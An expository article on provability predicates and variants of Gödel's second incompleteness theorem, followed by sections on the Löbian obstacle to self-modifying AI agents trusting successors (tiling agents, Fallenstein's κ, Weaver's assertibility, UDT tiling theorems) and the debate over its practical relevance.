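Some Rosser predicates satisfy D3, but none satisfies provable Σ1-completeness. Let σ be a Σ1 sentence equivalent to "¬σ has a proof, and no earlier number codes a proof of σ". PA proves □ᴿσ → ¬σ, so if T proved σ → □ᴿσ, it would prove ¬σ. Since T is consistent, it would then have no proof of σ, so σ would be true. But T proves every true Σ1 sentence, so it would also prove σ, contradicting its consistency.

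### Three ways to state consistency

So far, consistency has meant ¬□⊥. This is the statement that goes with Löb's conditions, but Hilbert and Bernays used a different one, and so did Gödel:

- *Hilbert and Bernays:* no formula is provable together with its negation.
- *Löb:* ⊥ is not provable.
- *Gödel:* some formula is not provable.

Hilbert and Bernays's statement implies Löb's, because T proves □¬⊥ by D1. Löb's statement implies Gödel's, because ⊥ is a formula. For the standard predicate, all three are equivalent, since T proves that every formula follows from a contradiction. For other predicates, T may prove a weaker one of these three statements without proving a stronger one.

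Two ways of stating consistency are not equivalent for Mostowski's predicate □ᴹ, which excludes the sentence ⊥. T proves ¬□ᴹ⊥, but it doesn't prove that 0 = 1 and its negation are never both provable in Mostowski's sense. Neither of these two sentences is ⊥, so if T proved this, it would prove its own consistency in the standard sense, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Rosser's definition doesn't guarantee Hilbert and Bernays's statement either. It compares proofs of φ with proofs of ¬φ, and proofs of ¬φ with proofs of ¬¬φ, which is not the same formula as φ. T may therefore be unable to rule out that φ and ¬φ both pass. Arai avoided this by writing formulas in a normal form in which ¬¬φ and φ are identical. For both φ and ¬φ to pass, each would then need a proof that comes before any proof of the other, which is impossible. The construction above also yields Hilbert and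 Bernays's statement, because no assignment makes both φ and ¬φ true.

Kurahashi separates Löb's statement from Gödel's with a predicate that satisfies D1–D3. A formula counts as provable if it has a proof y such that, for every z < y that codes a proof of ⊥, the formula has at most z quantifier alternations. Each formula has a fixed number k of alternations, and PA can check that no number below k codes a proof of ⊥. PA therefore proves, for each formula separately, that it is provable in the new sense exactly if it is provable in the standard sense. This gives D1–D3, so T does not prove Löb's statement, ¬□⊥. But PA does prove Gödel's statement, that some formula is unprovable in the new sense. If T is consistent, ⊥ is such a formula, and if some z codes a proof of ⊥, so is any formula with more than z alternations.

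| Predicate | D1 | D2 | D3 | T proves Hilbert and Bernays's statement | T proves Löb's | T proves Gödel's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≠ x | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mostowski | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Feferman | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Arai, with D2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Arai, with D3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kurahashi, limited quantifiers | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
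| Standard | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

So D1–D3 do not give the theorem as Gödel stated it in 1931. For that, T must prove that provability is closed under modus ponens and that every logically valid formula is provable, each as a single sentence about all formulas. Franco Montagna showed in 1979 that these two requirements and D1 also suffice for Löb's theorem, without a separate assumption of D3.

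### Hilbert and Bernays's original conditions

The conditions that Hilbert and Bernays stated in 1939 look rather different from Löb's:

- HB1: if T ⊢ φ → ψ, then T ⊢ □φ → □ψ.
- HB2: T ⊢ Pr(⌜¬φ(x)⌝) → Pr(⌜¬φ(ẋ)⌝).
- HB3: T ⊢ f(x) = 0 → Pr(⌜f(ẋ) = 0⌝), for every primitive recursive function f.

HB2 requires T to prove that if a negated formula with a free variable is provable, so is every sentence obtained by replacing the variable with a numeral. HB3 requires T to prove that true results of certain routine calculations are provable.

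For a Σ1 predicate, these conditions imply that T does not prove Hilbert and Bernays's consistency statement. Take Gödel's sentence G, which T proves equivalent to a sentence ∀xδ(x), where δ(x) is a mechanical check. Reasoning in T, suppose that G is provable. By HB1 and HB2, δ(n̄) is provable for every n. But G is equivalent to its own unprovability, so it is false, and the check fails for some n. By HB3, ¬δ(n̄) is also provable for that n. So if no formula is provable together with its negation, G is unprovable and therefore true. T proves this implication but not G, so it cannot prove the consistency statement.

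Kurahashi shows that neither the Hilbert–Bernays conditions (HB1–HB3) nor Löb's conditions (D1–D3) imply the other set. Some Rosser predicates satisfy HB1–HB3 but violate D3. For these predicates, T proves Löb's consistency statement, ¬□⊥, so HB1–HB3 don't yield the theorem for that statement. Conversely, a predicate can satisfy D1–D3 for all sentences but treat large numerals differently, so that HB2 fails. The predicate that limits quantifiers satisfies both sets, so neither set is enough to yield the theorem for Gödel's consistency statement.

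Jeroslow (1973), in *Redundancies in the Hilbert-Bernays derivability conditions for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, showed that versions of the third condition, together with D1, are enough to prove a form of the theorem. He replaced G with a sentence J equivalent to "my negation is provable". For a Σ1 predicate, J is a Σ1 sentence, so provable Σ1-completeness gives J → □J. J also implies □¬J by definition. If T proved Hilbert and Bernays's statement, it would therefore prove ¬J, and then □¬J by D1. Since □¬J is equivalent to J, T would be inconsistent. The argument never combines two proofs into one, so it applies even to systems that cannot prove their own closure under the cut rule, a relative of modus ponens. For the same reason, T cannot prove Hilbert and Bernays's statement for Mostowski's predicate, which satisfies provable Σ1-completeness, although T proves the two weaker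 statements.

### How little is enough

Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, weakens the assumptions further by showing that HB1 is redundant. The proof above used HB1 only to pass from G to the equivalent sentence ∀xδ(x), and one can choose a fixed point that already has this form.

For Löb's statement, he replaces D2 with two weaker principles:

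- E: if T ⊢ φ ↔ ψ, then T ⊢ □φ ↔ □ψ.
- C: T ⊢ □φ ∧ □ψ → □(φ ∧ ψ).

Together with D3, E and C still imply that T does not prove ¬□⊥. By D3, □G implies □□G. By E, □G also implies □¬□G, since G is equivalent to ¬□G. C combines the two into □(□G ∧ ¬□G), and E turns this into □⊥. So T proves that ¬□⊥ implies ¬□G, and hence G. All three assumptions are needed. Mostowski's predicate satisfies C and D3 but not E, Arai's predicate with D2 satisfies E and C but not D3, and one of Kurahashi's Rosser predicates satisfies E and D3 but not C.

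E, C and D3 give only a weaker version of Löb's theorem, in which T proves φ if it proves □(φ ∧ □χ) → φ for every sentence χ. To show that these principles are weaker than D2 and D3, Kurahashi constructs a predicate that satisfies them and for which PA proves ¬□ξ for an unprovable sentence ξ. T then proves □ξ → ξ but not ξ, so the full theorem fails for this predicate. For the standard predicate, Löb's theorem and the second incompleteness theorem follow from each other, but under weaker assumptions the second incompleteness theorem can hold without Löb's theorem. Kurahashi recovers the full Löb's theorem by keeping D2 and weakening D3 instead, for example to □φ → □□□φ.

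### The modal logics of other predicates

GL describes the standard predicate, but other predicates have their own logics. *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025) gives an overview of these logics. The principles common to all provability predicates form a logic called N, which has only propositional logic and the rule "from A, infer □A". Adding the axiom K gives the logic K, which is the logic of certain predicates that satisfy D2. Adding ¬□⊥ as well gives KD, the logic of certain Rosser predicates.

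No predicate has exactly the logic K4, which corresponds to D1–D3, because any predicate satisfying those conditions also satisfies Löb's axiom. Richard Montague excluded every logic that extends K and contains □A → A. The proof needs only D1. If T proved □G → G for Gödel's sentence G, it would prove ¬□G, since G implies ¬□G. It would then prove G and, by D1, □G, which contradicts ¬□G. Changing the predicate can make "consistency" provable, but no provability predicate lets a consistent T prove its soundness schema.

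Without D2, ¬□⊥ and ¬(□A ∧ □¬A) become different principles. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2022) separates them by finding Rosser predicates whose logics contain the first but not the second. The 2025 overview left open whether five logics with principle C but without E are the logics of any predicate. *Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2026) proves that all five are. Instead of using accessible worlds, the proof assigns each point a set of formulas, and the closure of that set determines which formulas □A are true at that point.

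### Do these predicates express provability?

One can object that these predicates make consistency true by definition. PA would prove ¬□ᴹ⊥ even if T were inconsistent, and likewise the corresponding sentence for Feferman's predicate. It would also prove the sentence for Rosser's predicate, provided some proof of ¬⊥ came before any proof of ⊥. An argument that works whether or not T is consistent is no evidence that T is consistent. Reading ¬□ᴹ⊥ as "T does not prove ⊥" is also circular. It assumes that T is consistent, because Mostowski's predicate picks out the theorems of T only if ⊥ is not among them. The standard sentence ¬□⊥ has its intended meaning without that assumption.

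The opposing view is that these examples show that the theorem really depends on how one expresses provability. The first incompleteness theorem needs only a formula that picks out the right sentences. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) takes this to be an essential difference between the two theorems. According to *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018), the usual philosophical reading assumes that every formula that can reasonably be said to express provability satisfies the conditions. This assumption is not a theorem, and one cannot defend it by dismissing every formula that violates the conditions. Feferman's predicate is the hardest to dismiss, because he changed neither the coding nor the notion of proof.

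*Visibility Theory* proposes an independent test: the principles of provability should remain intuitively correct when "true" replaces "provable", except in paradoxical cases. D2 and D3 pass. So does ¬□⊥, since a falsehood is not true. Löb's axiom fails because it would make every sentence true. By this test, the standard predicate is not obviously a better candidate than one that escapes the theorem.

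The objection about evidence seems right, since nobody should trust T more because it proves ¬□ᴹ⊥. But it doesn't refute the claim that the theorem depends on the choice of predicate, because that claim is about what the theorem assumes. The choice of sentence to express consistency also matters. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) reports Sergei Artemov's conclusion that the theorem does not exclude elementary consistency proofs if one keeps the original formulation of consistency instead of using a single arithmetical sentence.

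### Checking a claim of self-proved consistency

Anyone who claims that a system proves its own consistency should be able to answer these questions:

1. Is the theory that gives the proof the same as the theory whose consistency it proves? PA proves that Q is consistent, which is no exception to the theorem.
2. Does the theory include enough arithmetic, and is there independent reason to think it consistent? An inconsistent theory proves every consistency statement.
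3. Which sentence expresses consistency? A proof of Gödel's statement may not amount to a proof of Löb's, nor a proof of Löb's to one of Hilbert and Bernays's.
4. How does the predicate describe the axioms and the proofs? Look for clauses that exclude a sentence, require the axioms to be consistent or compare the order of proofs.
5. Which of D2 and D3 can the theory not prove for this predicate? If it proves both and also proves ¬□⊥, it is inconsistent.
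6. Would the same proof go through if the theory were inconsistent? If so, it gives no reason to trust the theory.

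## Checking whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does

An agent that acts only on proofs has a problem when it considers building another agent like itself, because it then needs the soundness schema for its own theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, an October 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. They say that an agent design tiles if agents of that design approve successors of the same design indefinitely. They had in mind an AI that rewrites itself many times and whose designers want the last version to pursue the same goals as the first, so each version has to judge the next one correctly.

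### Where the parent's reasoning stops

Let G be a sentence stating that the agent reaches its goal. The agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to G. Building a successor is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof of Build → G. Suppose the successor has the same goal, the same theory T and the same rule. The parent would like to assume Build and reason as follows:

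1. The successor will take some action b.
2. It takes b only if it has found a proof in T of Do(b) → G. So □(Do(b) → G).
3. Therefore Do(b) → G.
4. The successor takes b, so G.

Lines 1 and 2 describe the successor's program, which the parent can inspect, and line 4 is modus ponens. Line 3 needs the sentence □φ → φ, where φ is Do(b) → G. By Löb's theorem, T proves that sentence only if it proves φ. The parent could therefore finish the argument only by proving in advance that each action the successor might take leads to G. But a parent usually builds a successor to find good actions that the parent could not have found. Under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean Principle, a parent must be able to approve a successor whose actions it cannot predict, by reasoning about how the successor decides.

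The successor here need not be any cleverer than its parent. The parent cannot even approve an exact copy of itself.

A milder version of the problem has an easy solution. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers a machine with an assistant that only proves theorems. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine knows □A but cannot infer A. It can still ask for the proof and check it. A parent deciding whether to build a successor cannot do this, because the successor has not found any proofs yet.

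Limiting the length of proofs does not obviously help either. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most a given length, which applies to programs that stop searching for a proof after a fixed time.

### Chains of weaker theories

The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent using T₃ can complete line 3 for a successor using T₂, which can approve one using T₁, which can approve one using T₀, where the chain ends. Starting with a higher theory only delays the end, and each generation can prove less than the one before, which is a drawback in a process meant to improve the agent.

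To continue forever, we need a descending sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, … with no last member, where each Uₙ proves the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁. The simplest attempt is to let Uₙ be PA plus all sentences □ₙ₊₁φ → φ, where □ₙ₊₁ is the standard provability predicate of Uₙ₊₁. (The definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma takes care of that.)

These theories are all inconsistent. Let C be the sentence "some Uₙ is consistent", and reason in PA + C. Take an n for which Uₙ is consistent. Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves C. Since Uₙ also contains PA, PA + C must be consistent. PA + C therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves ¬C. Each Uₙ then proves both that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent and that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.

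The first repair in the draft puts a guard on each step. Choose a mechanical check ψ(x) such that PA proves ψ(n̄) for every particular n but does not prove ∀xψ(x). One example is "x does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", where ZFC is the usual axiom system for set theory. Now let Uₙ be PA plus all sentences

ψ(n̄) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

Since PA proves ψ(n̄), Uₙ still proves the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁, and every agent in the chain can approve the next. The proof of inconsistency now fails, because PA cannot prove that all the guards hold. If ZFC is consistent, so are these theories, because they do not rule out that ψ fails at some enormous number c. U_c would then add nothing to PA, and the chain would have a last useful member.

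The drawback is that every Uₙ proves that ψ fails somewhere. The argument about C also works for the theories Uₙ + ∀xψ(x), which prove that all the guards hold. PA then proves that each of these theories is inconsistent, so Uₙ proves ¬∀xψ(x). In the example above, every agent in the chain therefore believes that ZFC is inconsistent. This could affect what the agents do. An agent whose goal was to find a contradiction in ZFC could prove that an exhaustive search would succeed, and would then search forever.

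### Safety for κ steps

Benja Fallenstein proposed the other repair, in which all generations use the same theory. It adds to arithmetic a name κ for a natural number, without fixing which number it is. One way to set it up is to add to PA, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ−1)),

where □ is provability in the new theory. So if the theory proves something about κ, the agent may conclude that it holds for κ−1. The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. They hold trivially for 0. If they hold for k, then so does every theorem φ(κ), which is what the axioms for k+1 require.

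The agent's rule also changes. It now takes an action only if it can prove that the outcome will be safe for κ steps. In line 3, the successor has proved that its action is safe for κ steps, so the parent may conclude that it is safe for κ−1 steps. If building the successor is also safe, that makes κ safe steps for the parent, as its rule requires. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent and the successor follow the same rule in the same theory, so the design tiles, and none of the theory's theorems about ordinary numbers is false.

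This approach does not guarantee safety for any definite number of steps. With ⊥ for φ, the axiom becomes κ > 0 → ¬□⊥, so if the theory proved κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency. An agent that trusts its successor on these grounds therefore cannot conclude that even one step will be safe. People outside the system can take κ to be as large as they like, but the agent can't, so the approach does not cover goals that must hold forever. Weaver calls both constructions clever but finds that they have "a nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote that their methods only partly address the underlying puzzles.

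### From each instance to all instances

They also wanted a theory's trust in its own proofs to extend to general statements. If a theory S proves that every instance of A is provable in S, ∀n □A(n̄), then it should also prove ∀n A(n). Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the kind considered here does this for every A.

Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". The following argument about an arbitrary number n can be formalized in S. If n does not code such a proof, a finite computation verifies this, so A(n̄) is provable. If n does code such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n̄). So S proves ∀n □A(n̄). But ∀n A(n) is the statement that S is consistent, which S does not prove.

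The October 2013 draft claims to have met this aim, but that is impossible for a single theory and its own provability predicate. A descending chain can provide a step from one theory to another: if Uₙ proves that every instance of A is provable in Uₙ₊₁, then Uₙ proves ∀n A(n), as long as the soundness schema covers formulas with free variables. Likewise, the theory with κ lets the agent pass from "each instance is provable" to the general statement for κ−1. This may be enough for an agent that has to approve its successor, but neither theory trusts itself in the sense the aim seemed to require.

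### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's own solution leaves the theory's proofs as they are and changes what an agent may act on. One option is to let an agent act on □A whenever it may act on A. This handles the assistant, and proofs that are known to exist but are too long to write out, but it doesn't handle the quantified case or an agent that has proved "A or □A" without proving either part. Letting the agent ignore every □ would permit too much, because PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent", which becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1" without the references to provability.

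So Weaver adds a new predicate, "φ is assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for φ. (He writes it as a box; here it is Wφ, to keep it apart from provability.) Its main axioms are

- φ → Wφ;
- W(φ → ψ) → (Wφ → Wψ);
- W∀nφ(n) ↔ ∀nWφ(n̄).

There is no axiom Wφ → φ. Weaver's reason is that it would vouch for all justifications at once, including those that rely on it. A last axiom states that all the others are assertible. The system can then go through any of its own proofs line by line and show that each line is assertible, so it proves one sentence covering all its theorems:

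for every φ, □φ → Wφ.

This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the system never derives φ from Wφ. It could not do so in general, because W satisfies counterparts of D1–D3, so Löb's theorem applies to W too. Weaver illustrates this with a sentence L equivalent to ¬WL, the counterpart of Gödel's sentence. Adding WL → L would make the system inconsistent. For a similar reason, he does not assume "WL or not WL", since each alternative would make a contradiction assertible.

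Weaver then adds the rule that if A permits an action, so does WA. This handles all the cases above. From ∀n □A(n̄) the agent infers ∀n WA(n̄) and then W∀nA(n), which permits whatever ∀n A(n) does.

Weaver proves that if the starting arithmetical theory is sound, the extended system never proves a false arithmetical sentence and never proves that one is assertible. Consistency is not enough, because the system that starts from PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. That system also proves that all its theorems are assertible, just as a system with a sound starting theory does, so such a proof is no evidence of soundness. The confidence comes from whoever chose the starting theory and adopted the rule for action.

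Delegating actions to a successor is harder, as the parent must now approve every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act, which turns it back into an assistant. If it has to act, he uses numbers κ₁, κ₂, … without definite values, where each κᵢ is κᵢ₊₁ + 1. The i-th agent acts only on a proof that its action leads to G with κᵢ copies of W in front. The first agent can then reason about the second as follows:

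1. The second agent takes b only if the system proves that Do(b) implies G with κ₂ copies of W.
2. That implication is therefore assertible.
3. If the second agent takes b, then Do(b) is assertible as well.
4. So G holds with κ₂ + 1 copies of W, which is κ₁ copies.

Step 2 replaces the line that failed in the original argument. But no agent in the chain obtains G itself, and later agents seem to be held to stricter standards than earlier ones. Weaver considers the standards effectively equivalent because the numbers have no definite values. He doubts that the problem of delegated action, as posed, has any standard solution.

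### Expected utility instead of proof

A real agent is uncertain about most things and cannot wait for proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to prove tiling for agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts its later decisions if it would not prefer to change them given the chance.

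An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Under most decision theories, you should not pay once you have seen heads, even though you would have wanted to commit to paying beforehand. An agent that follows one of these theories therefore has a reason, before the toss, to change its own future behaviour, while a UDT agent has no such reason because it would pay anyway.

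One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in one step. Its tiling theorem has a two-line proof. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If the world is fair, meaning that rewards depend only on outward behaviour, both policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Some assumption like this is necessary, since an environment could give lower rewards to agents that don't modify themselves. But Demski and colleagues do not find the result very satisfying. One computation has settled every decision in advance, so there is no later decision-maker to trust, and no powerful agent could feasibly carry out that computation.

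UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, while uncertain about the others, which fits the Vingean Principle better, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, an agent might choose between a red and a green button twice and forget its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. Such an agent has a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. A first theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes these cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues reject this assumption as an explanation of trust because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

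Their main theorem replaces that assumption with five others:

- A self-modification changes the response to one other observation and cannot force further self-modifications.
- Its expected utility equals that of an outwardly identical action together with the changed response.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not what it will choose.
- It is certain that the later choice it makes on its own would also be the best one in combination with its present action.
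- It expects to do at least as well by leaving the later choice to its own procedure as by fixing the best pair of actions now.

For the agent, modifying itself is worth no more than the best pair of actions, which is worth no more than acting now and leaving the later choice open, so it has no reason to modify itself.

The last assumption is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. The agent also has to estimate its own future estimates, and there is no safe way to do that in ordinary probability theory. Demski and colleagues suggest building on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before there has been time to prove or refute them, but they only conjecture that it will give a better theorem.

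These theorems avoid Löb's theorem, but they establish less than the original problem required. An agent that does not strictly prefer to change itself may still be indifferent, so it could make a change that removes a safety property. The model includes only self-modifications that replace particular responses with others, so it excludes an agent that builds something much more capable than itself using methods it does not fully understand.

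### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued in 2013 that Löb's theorem is not a practical obstacle to an AI verifying its own modifications. He was commenting on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into the theorem, and that computer scientists routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable. In his view, an AI can choose modifications that are easy to verify. It might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many classes and list every possible transition between them, which leaves a finite system whose properties an algorithm can decide. Or it might accept only modifications that come with a proof of safety. That would rule out some safe ones, but Steinhardt did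 not think this was much of a restriction.

Fallenstein replied that undecidability was not the problem, since everyone agrees that many useful programs can be verified. The difficulty lies in the argument for the safety of Steinhardt's second proposal, which assumes that a modification is safe if it comes with a proof that it is safe. People can reason this way about the first AI, but the AI cannot reason this way about its successor. It also cannot check everything in detail. Whoever builds the first AI will not understand the design of the millionth and must rely on the general principle that safe AIs build only safe AIs, and the first AI must do the same. Paul Christiano added that no known formal framework captures the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

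*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) helps separate the two problems. It proves that if agents may be arbitrary programs, no automated check can accept all improvements to an agent and nothing else. This is an undecidability limit. A check that requires proofs from a sound system never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones. That supports Steinhardt as long as missing those improvements is acceptable. But the paper assumes that the proof system is sound, which an agent reasoning within the system cannot prove.

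Steinhardt thought one should use better methods instead of developing a branch of logic to rescue the naive argument that fails at line 3. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that the difficulty will prevent anyone from building AI. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein calls the agent that acts only on proofs a toy model and says that no realistic AI will prove that its actions lead to good outcomes.

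She argues for working on it anyway because repeated self-modification requires extreme confidence in each step. For an AI to keep its goals through a billion rewrites with 99% probability, the risk at each rewrite could be at most about one in 100 billion. Steinhardt had suggested martingales, a statistical tool that can limit the total risk of failure over very long periods. Fallenstein accepted that they allow somewhat larger risks at some steps, but most steps would still need extreme confidence. Experiments cannot provide it, because nobody can test in advance how a system will behave once it is far more powerful than its makers, and formal proof is the only method she knows of that might.

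That argument supports using proofs somewhere in such a system, but it doesn't show that the agent has to prove the soundness of its own theory. The two sides never settled whether some other kind of reasoning would do. Steinhardt agreed that this was roughly where they differed, and he thought it likely that some form of reasoning closer to the human kind is both safe enough and not subject to Löb's theorem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gives him some support. It considers procedures that estimate quantities from heuristic arguments and revise the estimates as new arguments come in. Such a procedure might trust itself in the sense that it would change its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, and Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this. But nobody has yet built a procedure of the required kind. Giving up formal proof is also not enough by itself. *Löb-Safe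 Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they admit self-referential sentences, because they satisfy the same conditions as provability and also assume some form of self-trust.
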